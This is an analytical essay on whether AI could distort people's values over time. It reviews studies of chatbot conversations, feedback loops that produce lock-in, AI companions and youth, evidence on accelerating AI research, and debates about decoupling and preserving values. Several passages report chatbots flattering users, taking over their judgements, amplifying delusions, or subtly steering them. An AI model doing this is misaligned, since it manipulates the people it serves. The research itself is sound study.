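Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got higher approval than average in all three categories. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted or made judgements against their own values. (Unlike the main sample, the rated conversations included some apparent cases of distorted value judgements.) Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

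Training directly on such ratings could therefore reward an assistant for taking over people's judgements as well as for flattering them. Developers often instead train a *preference model*, which learns to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite bad answers. When it chose the best of up to 32 answers, the share that took over the user's judgement changed little. This suggests that ordinary training wouldn't make the problem much worse or fix it.

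Rated conversations are also the only ones Anthropic keeps long enough to show a trend. In a sample of more than 500,000, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People were discussing personal subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for them to explain all of it. Users may have become more willing to confide in an AI. Or, as models made fewer plain errors, people may have sent fewer complaints about bad code, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that AI's influence on any given person is growing.

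### How many people a rare pattern reaches

One conversation in 2,100 sounds negligible, but AI use is very common. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults said they used AI every day. Sharma and colleagues assume, conservatively, that a popular chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found for Claude, that gives

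100,000,000 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 48,000 severe value-judgement cases a day

and roughly half a million a day if moderate cases count too. Other chatbots have different users and different habits, so the true figures could be several times higher or lower.

The number of people involved is even less certain, because the study looked at each conversation separately. If the same 48,000 people have one severe conversation every day, they are affected very heavily, which might be a tragedy for them but would hardly change a society's average values. If different people have them each day, more than 17 million people a year are affected, once each. That could change the average, but only if a single conversation has a lasting effect, and the experiments give little sign that it does. The most likely danger to a whole society's values may be small influences on ordinary users that no classifier would call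 severe.

### Converging on one view

AI might make people's values more alike and then keep them from changing, rather than make them wander as the term "value drift" suggests. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a loop in which an AI learns opinions from its users, repeats them, and then learns from users it has already influenced.

Suppose that the parents in a village ask an AI how strict to be with their children. The AI bases its answer on what parents have told it, but each parent hears the answer as an independent opinion and becomes more confident. The AI then picks up this extra confidence as if it were new evidence. In the paper's model, trust is a number: 0 means ignoring someone, and 1 means giving their opinion the same weight as one's own. Each time confidence travels round the loop, it is multiplied by

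number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

If the result is below 1, the feedback fades and people eventually find the right answer. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady pace. The group's initial errors then outweigh everything it learns later, and everyone becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, the loop reaches this threshold when trust is only 0.1 in each direction.

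The threshold may be harder to reach than that suggests. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the AI does the same, and divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the number of users cancels out. Confidence then grows without limit only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Sharma and colleagues found severe deference of this kind in only about one conversation in 3,900, although many people may trust an AI more than themselves without telling it so.

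The researchers also simulated the loop, using a small language model to play both 100 people and an authority. On four contentious topics, the simulated people's opinions collapsed towards one extreme. But they were instructed to consult the authority and update their views, so the result shows little about real people.

Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share what they wrote. Language models extracted 5.4 million concepts from about 838,000 conversations and picked out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. The researchers arranged all the concepts in a tree, with similar ones on nearby branches. For a single pair of concepts, their main measure amounts to

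diversity = log(concepts on the smallest branch holding both) ÷ log(concepts in the whole tree)

In a tree of a million concepts, two concepts that share a branch of a thousand concepts score 0.5, and two that share only the trunk score 1.

The results were mixed. The diversity of value-related concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity turned downward all three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, as expected from the loop if new versions have learned from more recent users. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions appeared to reduce each person's diversity on all six measures, but the result was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure.

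Much of this has a more ordinary explanation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 95% of the users in a larger version of WildChat had only one conversation, so a change in the collection may just reflect different users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that WildChat also contains far too many expert users and automated requests to represent ordinary use. And the concepts in a message needn't be the writer's values. If a thousand students ask for help with the same essay on euthanasia, diversity falls even if none of them has changed her mind.

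### Convergence and wandering from the same loop

The same feedback loop can produce both convergence and drift. In the earlier toy model, an AI misread a person's values by one unit, and she moved a tenth of the way towards what it gave her. If a million people share that AI, and it reads their average and always errs by one unit in the same direction, each round removes a tenth of the remaining differences between them. After 20 rounds, only 12% of the original differences remain, and the average has moved two units. People now largely agree, but on values that few of them held at the start. If their values then stop changing, the drift has ended in value lock-in, and hardly anyone is left who remembers why the old values seemed better.

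If each person instead has an assistant that learns only from her, there is no shared influence to make people's values more alike. Each person and her assistant can drift in a different direction, and society becomes more varied. Companies are making assistants more personal, which favours variety, but they also train them on data from everybody, which favours convergence. The laboratory evidence doesn't settle which outcome to expect. Rahman and colleagues found that people's value profiles were less spread out after they had talked to a chatbot, but saw no sign that people were converging on a common ranking of values.

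The clearest cases of individuals going astray involve beliefs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered relatively severe delusions, and found that person and chatbot had amplified each other's false beliefs. In the Claude data, most conversations that put beliefs at risk also escalated, with the user building on each confirmation. When value judgements were at risk, people kept asking for verdicts on the same sort of question, and most conversations stayed level. There is therefore some evidence of a runaway loop within a single conversation for beliefs, but not yet for values.

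### Following the same people

Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024, so they could separate changes in individuals from changes in who was using the product. Users as a group began to give Copilot more complex tasks, but individuals changed little. Their messages became only 6–10% more complex, while the group's change was about three times as large because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Societies change in much the same way when new generations replace older ones.

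Karnam and colleagues found more change over a longer period. To obtain data without relying on the companies, they had 300 adults request their own ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donate them. Between December 2022 and January 2026, people came to discuss a wider range of subjects, including more about health and mental health, and more of them treated ChatGPT as a companion. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions for continuing the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

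That last figure doesn't show that people became four times as easy to lead, because later versions of ChatGPT also steered conversations more. Over the whole period, participants took up about 43% of its suggestions. The study included only people with at least 100 conversations, so it misses those who tried ChatGPT and soon gave it up. The finding still matters for drift because suggestions about what to discuss next also influence what people think about. The Copilot study may have been too short to detect such changes, or people may use a search assistant differently from a companion.

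Neither study measured values. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) did survey the same people twice, about a year apart. They were users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and the study found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 came back for the second survey. The researchers corrected for dropouts statistically, but no correction can fully recover the missing answers. A similar survey with a values questionnaire would come much closer to testing Step 2. Developers could help with such research. OpenAI collaborated on an experiment for *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), in which people talked to an AI every day for a month so that researchers could see how their preferences changed.

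### Young users

Young people are especially important to the value drift argument because values formed early tend to last. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a finding by Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of media, that 75% of teenagers use AI for companionship, though this presumably includes many who do so only occasionally. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of evidence on people aged 13 to 18, describes these years as a sensitive period of brain development. It warns that teenagers will treat a general-purpose chatbot socially, and that it can become a companion in private, whatever its makers intended. It also points to real benefits for teenagers who are isolated or have no adult they trust.

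*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) reports that some parents worried AI companions would promote values at odds with their family's beliefs about politics, sexual identity and sexual behaviour. This is evidence of parents' fears rather than of changed values, and parents had similar fears about television and pop music. But it does point to a plausible way for values to drift. The daughters of immigrants from plough-using countries seem to have learned their norms about women's work partly at home, and a companion that a teenager confides in every evening could weaken the influence of such norms without ever arguing against them.

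New generations replace older ones slowly, so even a large effect on teenagers would take a long time to show in a country's averages. If AI companions moved the values of everyone now growing up by 20% of a survey scale, the adult average would move by only 1.6% of the scale in five years, which a survey could easily miss, and by nearly 7% in twenty. By then the first of those teenagers would be in their thirties and much harder to influence. Surveys that begin at 18 would therefore detect the change late. To catch it in time, researchers would have to ask 13-year-olds about their values now and ask the same people again as they grow up.

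## Whether AI speeds up social change more than the understanding of value change

A study that follows 13-year-olds until they are 30 takes 17 years, however much AI helps with the analysis. If society goes through several generations' worth of change in that time, the results will come too late for the people they describe. Christiano had this situation in mind in Step 3, when he gave perhaps a 50% chance that AI would speed up the causes of drift radically more than it would speed up our understanding of how to prevent it. In 2018 he had almost nothing to measure for either speed. Researchers now know a good deal about how fast AI itself is improving, but much less about the two speeds he was comparing.

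### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, forecasts that AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. The forecast is based on how quickly research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a system of a given ability falls about tenfold, so the number of such systems that can run grows about 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at nearly AI's rate.

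Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, the paper calculates that a century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort, or nearly a doubling every year. It then raises the requirement to 10,000-fold, because some research also needs laboratories and physical experiments. In the paper's conservative scenario, where the largest training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, a thousand times the required increase.

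That margin is wide enough to allow for large errors in the growth rates, but not for a mistake about what drives progress. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* broadly accepts the forecast, but acknowledges that institutional or cultural changes may have mattered as much to past progress as labour and ideas. If so, limits that the model leaves out could slow progress even with a vast supply of artificial researchers.

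The Forethought paper also says that technology can speed up without people speeding up. It asks readers to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 with all its inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the time to understand each development before deciding what to do about it, which seems to support Step 3. But they would also have less time for things that can change their values, such as watching television, arguing with their children or spending time with an influential new friend. If human learning is slow, the learning that changes people's values may be slow too.

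### How fast AI research is moving

The best measurements of the pace of AI research come from one company, Anthropic. In July 2026, it said that its Claude Opus 5 model was not close to replacing its research staff and had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, to cross the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect its AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the reason. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) reports that in September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

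From mid-August to late October, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main finding was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

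METR published on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this claim on what it expects from future models, and that the system card for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, still says that this model probably falls short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the line in July. Within four months, the company went from reporting no doubling to expecting one.

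Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. He added that the exact size of the speed-up is hard to know. The evidence also depends on models that only Anthropic can use. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in pace.

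A doubled pace could level off, or it could feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what separates the two cases. AI progress keeps accelerating without extra staff or computing power if

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They put the gain in capability from better algorithms at about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

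Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real gain has been at most about 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive after its models had gained 16 points, which works out to about 9% for each point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers exaggerated, but also that the gain per point is rising. By the time of METR's report, staff who used the best internal model put their productivity at about twelve times normal, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If they were right, and if productivity translated fully into research effort, the latest gain per point would pass the 15% mark as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5.

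They were probably not right, because a company whose researchers all got twelve times as much useful research done should have improved its models at more than twice the usual rate. Either the staff overestimated their gains or something else, such as waiting for experiments, held the company back. The speed of progress alone also can't show whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that a self-amplifying loop can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that rapid progress can happen without such a loop.

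### From AI research to people's lives

Faster AI research can cause value drift only if it leads to new technology, the technology changes how people live, and their new lives change what they care about. Step 3 is mainly about the last two of these effects, and much of the speedup may be lost between the research and any change in values.

Cunningham and colleagues give one reason. They show that narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, could keep accelerating while broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy, do not. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR had a similar worry about its own result: the doubling may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and not for "messy" ones.

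Businesses have changed much more slowly than AI models have. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Political resistance may slow change further. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

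But a firm's productivity is a poor guide to value drift. Output doesn't rise when a teenager tells a chatbot about her parents' divorce or a man asks one whether to forgive his brother. People were using AI this way within about three years of ChatGPT's release, while their employers were still working out how to use it. AI's influence on private life could therefore grow quickly even if the century-in-a-decade forecast is wrong.

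As a rough illustration, suppose that technology advances at ten times its normal speed and that each later stage in the chain passes on half of the extra speed. Daily life then changes 5.5 times as fast as normal, and values change 3.25 times as fast. The speed-up *a* is therefore 3.25, so research on prevention would need to go only 3.25 times as fast as normal to keep up. For values that change mainly when one generation replaces another, *a* would be close to one.

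The past century gives some reason to expect more than that. The Forethought paper lists the spread of human rights, feminism, fascism, state communism, animal rights and environmentalism among the developments that would have taken less time in a faster century. Technology helped several of these movements, but organisers also had to write pamphlets, train speakers and win people over town by town. AI could do much of that work quickly, but people would still take as long to grow up as they do now.

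### Why understanding might fall behind

The main argument that understanding will lag is that AI improves fastest at tasks where someone can check the answer. Developers train a model to reason by having it attempt a problem many times and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. This works well when a program can check the answers, as proof checkers do in mathematics and tests do in software. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the most striking gains had come in fields with easily verified answers. About a year later, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to continue, with breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier subjects.

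Understanding how to prevent bad value changes draws on moral philosophy, to judge which changes are bad, and long-run social science, to find out what causes them. Both are among those messier subjects, but they are difficult for different reasons.

| Field | Does research have to wait for events? | Can anyone check an answer quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No | Yes, by checking the proof |
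| Software | Rarely | Often, by running tests |
| Medicine | Yes, for trials | Yes, once the trial ends |
| Moral philosophy | Mostly not | No |
| Long-run value change | Yes, often for decades | Only parts of it |

The table helps explain why Dai has argued both that AI might speed up philosophy more than technology and that it might be especially bad at philosophy. The Forethought paper predicts that progress will speed up most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. Researchers in those fields can also check many of their answers, so these examples don't show what will happen in a field where there is time to think but no way to check the answers.

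Dai's writing on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, addresses this gap. People can do some philosophy without being able to say what makes a philosophical argument good. If nobody can state the standard, a developer can't program it and has to train the AI on human judgements instead. Suppose a hundred philosophers grade essays on whether a contented life among AI friends is a good life. A model trained on their grades will learn to write what they admire. If they share a blind spot, the model will learn to write essays that exploit it, and the high marks they give those essays will look like philosophical progress.

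Dai's view that manipulating people's values is easier than defending them rested on the same asymmetry. A company can see within seconds whether a reply kept someone talking, and a campaign can see within a day whether a message brought in donations. Both can train AI on those results. But it takes ten years to find out whether someone would endorse her new priorities ten years later, and even then she might be judging them by values that the AI helped to form. AI could therefore become good at changing what people care about well before anyone knows which changes to prevent.

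### What AI can add to understanding

Some of the research doesn't need new data or a theory of the good. The Forethought paper points out that AI researchers could re-examine old data and design far better experiments. Social scientists already have decades of surveys that follow the same people. An AI could search them for the events that come before lasting changes in values, such as moving to a city, losing a job or leaving a church, and then check whether the patterns hold in surveys it had not yet seen. This might take weeks instead of years. But surveys conducted before AI companions existed can't show how those companions affect people.

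AI is also improving at some kinds of judgement that once seemed hard to train. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made by human researchers and Claude during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. In another study they cite, reviewers rated AI-written research ideas highly compared with ideas written by people, though a third study found weaknesses in both AI's choice of ideas and how it carried them out. These results weaken the claim that AI can learn only what a program can mark. But people can learn whose judgement to trust in AI research because they see experiments fail after poor decisions. They may never find out that a decision about which values to protect was a poor one.

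Success in reducing measurable failures could mislead people for the same reason. Flattery is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can count how often a chatbot approves of conduct that most people would criticise. An AI researcher could try thousands of changes to the training and keep those that lowered the count. The chatbot might then stop praising people who litter but still subtly encourage each user to see every conflict from their own side. Researchers would have solved only the part of the problem that they knew how to describe, but as the count improved, people would see less reason to pay for work on the rest.

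In the 2018 exchange, Christiano suggested that if the danger comes mainly from AI being worse at philosophical problems than at other things, one of the most promising responses is to make it better at them. He thought that work on *factored cognition* was a reasonable way to try, and that *debate* might help similarly. In factored cognition, AI systems break a hard question into smaller ones that can be answered separately. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. Both aim to let people check answers that they could not check as a whole.

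How far research can settle moral questions depends on whether they can be broken into parts that researchers can check. One example is whether it would be bad if most people's closest friend were an AI. Researchers can check whether such people are lonelier and see less of their families, but they can't check in the same way whether friendship is worth less when one friend can't be hurt by the other. Someone who has settled all the factual questions may therefore still not know what to think. Breaking up the question would help by showing people exactly where they disagree, but the part that research can't settle might decide whether a change counts as drift worth preventing.

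Dai called Christiano's suggestion totally reasonable but wanted people to pursue other ideas too. Shah was more hopeful and expected that developers could easily get a well-motivated AI to see that it should help people understand their values. Dai agreed, but thought that giving this help would be much harder.

Some of the research might also be able to wait. Christiano thought that people could postpone the question of how to reflect well until they were ready to reflect, whereas helping them avoid errors in the meantime might be more urgent. If he was right, people wouldn't need a complete moral philosophy to prevent those errors. They would need to understand enough to avoid doing anything irreversible while AI or their descendants worked out the rest. That would reduce the amount of research required, which matters as much as faster research for keeping up with social change. But it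 wouldn't remove the problem. Dai doubted that people who are still very unsure what they value can tell which actions are irreversible in the sense that matters.

### Who is doing the work

In 2018, Dai estimated that about 20 people were working on AI motivation and none on value corruption. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. It thinks the true number is a few thousand, because the analysis included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. These figures cover many dangers besides misaligned motives, so they aren't directly comparable with Dai's 20. Nobody has published a separate count for value corruption.

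Zero is almost certainly too low a count of people working on value drift now, since psychologists, economists and company researchers have begun to study flattery, moral deference and AI companions. Few of them would say they work on value drift, and most study effects that last minutes or weeks. If even half of the 1,100 worked on motivation, Christiano's ratio of ten people on motivation to one on drift would require 55 people on drift. It would be surprising if that many studied the long-run question full time.

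How people use AI researchers may soon matter more than how many human researchers there are. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. AI companies spend on coding because it makes their next model better. No one has a comparable reason to run a million AI philosophers or social scientists, even if they would be good at the job. Understanding could therefore fall behind through lack of demand, which the argument about checkable answers leaves out, as well as through lack of ability.

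### Whether 50% is still reasonable

Step 3 holds only if AI greatly speeds up the social change that drives value drift and understanding fails to keep up. If social change does speed up that much, understanding seems likely to lag, because some of the research has to wait for people to live their lives, much of the rest is hard to check, and few people are funding it. The large speed-up itself is less certain. The evidence from Anthropic makes very fast AI research much more plausible than it was in 2018, but the executives' answers suggest that the effects are slow to spread, and surveys of values have not yet shown an acceleration due to AI.

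If there is a 60% chance that AI makes the relevant kinds of change several times faster within a few decades, and a 70% chance that understanding then falls far behind, Step 3 has a 42% chance of being true. Dai's fear that AI could set understanding back raises this a little, because the gap could then open even with modest social change. These inputs are guesses, and a reasonable person could get 25% or 65%. "Perhaps 50%" is a fair summary, if slightly high. The estimate also depends heavily on what "radically" means, because change is far more likely to outpace understanding by a factor of two than by a factor of ten.

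The estimate should rise well above 50% if surveys found that adults' values were changing several times faster than before in the countries that use AI most. It should fall substantially if AI produced work on a disputed moral question that philosophers on both sides accepted as progress, and if they still agreed after a few years of challenges.

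## Proposals for preventing unwanted value change

Steps 4 to 6 assume that research done in advance would help people prevent drift. After setting out the six steps, Christiano gave a reason to doubt that much more research is needed. If AI is aligned, he thought, people who care about drift already have a reasonable idea of how to avoid it. They can separate how their values develop from the events that make one group richer or stronger than another, which is called *decoupling*. In the extreme case, a person would live in isolation, or even wait in cold storage, then think and grow on her own schedule and take control of her resources once she was ready.

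### Letting AI compete on people's behalf

Christiano developed the idea in *Decoupling Deliberation from Competition* (2021). He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, which includes learning, talking to one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. People do both at once, and competition pushes them towards views and habits that help them win, whether or not they would choose these on reflection.

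Suppose Alice hands her property to an aligned AI. The AI invests, bargains and, if necessary, fights for her, so that her share of the world's wealth and power does not shrink while she thinks. It also keeps her safe and shields her from the side effects of competition, such as propaganda. She spends ten years reading, raising her children and arguing with friends. Once she has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells the AI, and it uses everything it has gained to pursue it. If this works, the demands of competition do not shape what she decides she wants.

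People can decouple deliberation from competition a little without AI, by competing first and deliberating later, but years of competition change them. They could also agree to pause competition, but the pause would have to cover economic growth as well as war, because either could give someone a lasting advantage. Aligned AI could compete on people's behalf while they deliberate, so no pause would be needed. For example, a forager band that would otherwise have lost its land to farming neighbours could have had machines farm and guard it while its members went on foraging.

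Decoupling lowers *a*, the speed of the changes that cause drift, instead of raising *b*, the speed of research. AI could make the economy change ten times as fast without making Alice's life change any faster. In the earlier example, where society went through 10 generations' worth of change before the research was done, Alice would go through only one.

### How sheltered deliberation can go wrong

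Christiano did not expect deliberation and competition to be completely decoupled, mainly because persuasion is part of both. Alice needs to talk to Bob to learn from him and reach a compromise, but the same conversations let Bob manipulate her. They could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, but either might become hostile in the meantime, making it hard to negotiate in good faith when they met again. A reader added that small groups who trust one another could still think well together, but would have trouble passing on what they learned to suspicious outsiders.

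Slow deliberation also has a drawback when power is shifting. Alice and Bob might both be willing to promise to treat the loser well while neither knows who will win. If their AI systems settle the contest before they finish talking, the winner no longer has the same reason to promise anything. Christiano suggested quickly making a minimal agreement, such as not to learn the result until they have worked out something better. This supports Step 5, because some protections are much easier to agree on before AI makes anyone dominant.

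Dai objected on more basic grounds, suspecting that people have deliberated as well as they have only because competition forced them to. In his account, the European Enlightenment's habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match their rivals' standard of living. A community sheltered from competition could reason badly forever without suffering for it. Dai also thought that norms of reasoning drift as clothing fashions do, because people use beliefs to signal who they are. He feared that competition had merely selected the groups that happened to drift toward useful norms.

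Christiano shared part of this worry. He said he was often grateful that some dysfunctional communities would probably lose out, and found it a bit scary to imagine a world that could only wait for them to come to their senses. But he saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck in bad habits of thought. Dai replied that such evidence is hard to get, and said he saw severe backsliding around him, on both sides of politics. An acquaintance he had trusted with much of his money feared for Dai's life because Dai was about to get a COVID vaccine.

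Dai put the loss from failures of deliberation at well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones. He thought that competition might halve the loss from easy failures but would prevent few of the hard ones. By his figures, giving up competition would lose about 5% of the future's value, so decoupling is worthwhile if competition would otherwise lose more than that by distorting people's values. We can't tell from Dai's figure whether decoupling is worthwhile, because he did not say how much of the loss competition would prevent.

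Christiano's view had changed considerably since 2018. In this exchange, he rated the value lost to bad deliberation, broadly defined, as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment. He was still more optimistic about the problem than Dai and gave it lower priority. Dai thought that a sane civilisation would have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it, and that almost nobody was doing so.

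### Whether competition will wait

Decoupling depends on an AI that works for a patient owner keeping up with everyone else's. It may fall behind because AI systems will probably help design their own successors, and Alice's AI has to check that each new version still serves her. A rival that is willing to let any successor have power can skip the check. If checking reduces annual growth from 10% to 9%, a rival that started with the same wealth as Alice is about two and a half times as rich after a century and nearly a hundred times as rich after five. Even a small reduction in growth from staying loyal may therefore be enough to let competition shape the future after all.

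A commenter on Christiano's post raised a related problem about space. If groups race to claim distant stars, some will soon be too far away to deliberate with anyone else. Christiano thought each year of delay would lose only about a billionth of the future's value. On that estimate, a thousand years of thought would lose about a millionth, so the difficulty is getting everyone to wait. He expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space, but did not know whether it would last long enough for biological humans to finish deliberating. He had imagined ten years or more, perhaps a generation, and conceded that this might be unrealistic.

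### Preserving goals in machines

An institution could also try to preserve people's goals directly, instead of sheltering people while they think. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that this will become technically feasible with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They claim that institutions run by such AI could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't predict that anyone will build such an institution.

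The proposals begin with ways to store a group's values. Writing preserves some of what people thought, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. An AI could spend years learning how an institution's founders would judge thousands of difficult cases, and the institution could keep an exact copy of the AI to consult later. Digital data need not degrade, because a computer can compare several copies and correct any that disagree. If each copy of one digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies fails about once in 3,400 cases, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. An earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies in many distant places.

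Perfect storage does not prevent an AI from changing its mind. To act sensibly it must learn about the world, and learning might change its goals as well as its beliefs. An AI told to protect families might, for instance, gradually change its idea of what a family is. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences:

- The institution could often reset its AI systems to an earlier version that it has tested thoroughly.
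- For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, give each the relevant facts in a different order and see whether they agree.
- Less experienced AI systems could supervise more experienced ones. If the original version heard a fair summary of what a later version planned and was sure that the plan broke a fundamental rule, the institution would treat this as a sign of drift.

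They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they are less sure of this than of the claims about storage. A majority vote protects only against random errors. If each of 101 copies independently had a 40% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time. If the chance were 60%, because the same new argument misled most of them, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time. Resets also don't remove a flaw that was in the original. And if the AI systems can suffer, repeatedly resetting them might be a serious wrong.

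Loyalty checks could ruin Alice's AI in a long contest, but they are less of a problem for the institution in this argument. It is already dominant and can stop anyone from building a rival, so it can take slow and wasteful precautions. This makes drift in the protecting AI easier to prevent, but only if most of the world's economic and military power backs one institution.

### The same tools as a danger

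Any method that lets an institution preserve good values would also let it preserve bad ones. The easiest way to keep an AI's values fixed is to keep it away from arguments that might change them, and *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could halt progress in philosophy, or in technology and society as a whole. A confused set of values could then last indefinitely because nobody would be allowed to discover the confusion.

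The institution would also be preserving its own goals rather than those of the people living under it. If it always did what its founders would have wanted, their great-grandchildren could come to want something quite different and be unable to bring it about. The great-grandchildren would see this as being ruled by the dead, even though it would prevent any loss of value by the founders' standard.

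Finnveden and colleagues think that values could become locked in without anyone planning it if people stopped dying of old age, no major technologies were left to invent, and AI could serve any goal equally well. Cohort replacement, one of the main ways public attitudes now change, would then largely stop. Even a small annual risk adds up over long periods. A society with a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it can never leave has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. People who want to keep future options open may therefore need some permanent protection against irreversible mistakes.

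One way to avoid both lock-in and drift would be to protect only a few broad values and leave people free to change the rest. Dearnaley has asked whether some abstract features of human life could be the protected values, if descendants would always endorse them on reflection, but he had no list of them. An institution protecting such values would still need an interpreter. Suppose that it must protect friendship, and most people come to have an AI as their closest friend. An interpreter that is an exact copy of a mind from 2030 would lock in the 2030 idea of friendship, while one that follows changing usage would accept whatever people then call friendship and so would not prevent drift.

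Another option is to protect the ways people change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This seems the better proposal, because nobody has to know the right values beforehand. But an AI that could manipulate voters could still change society's values through an approved route. To prevent that, the institution would need to distinguish manipulation from honest argument, which Dai thought nobody knew how to do.

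Christiano leaned towards a more modest measure, which was to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. He thought that most of the risk from easy failures came from people's ability to make a poor view permanent. He considered dictatorship a small part of that risk; a global democracy could also bind itself too early. Institutions could also increase their stability gradually, perhaps aiming at first to last only a few decades. Temporary protection gives less security against drift, but any mistake in it would end when the protection did.

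### When an AI can change the preferences it serves

Most people will first encounter unwanted value change through an AI assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what an AI should aim for when its actions can change what its user wants.

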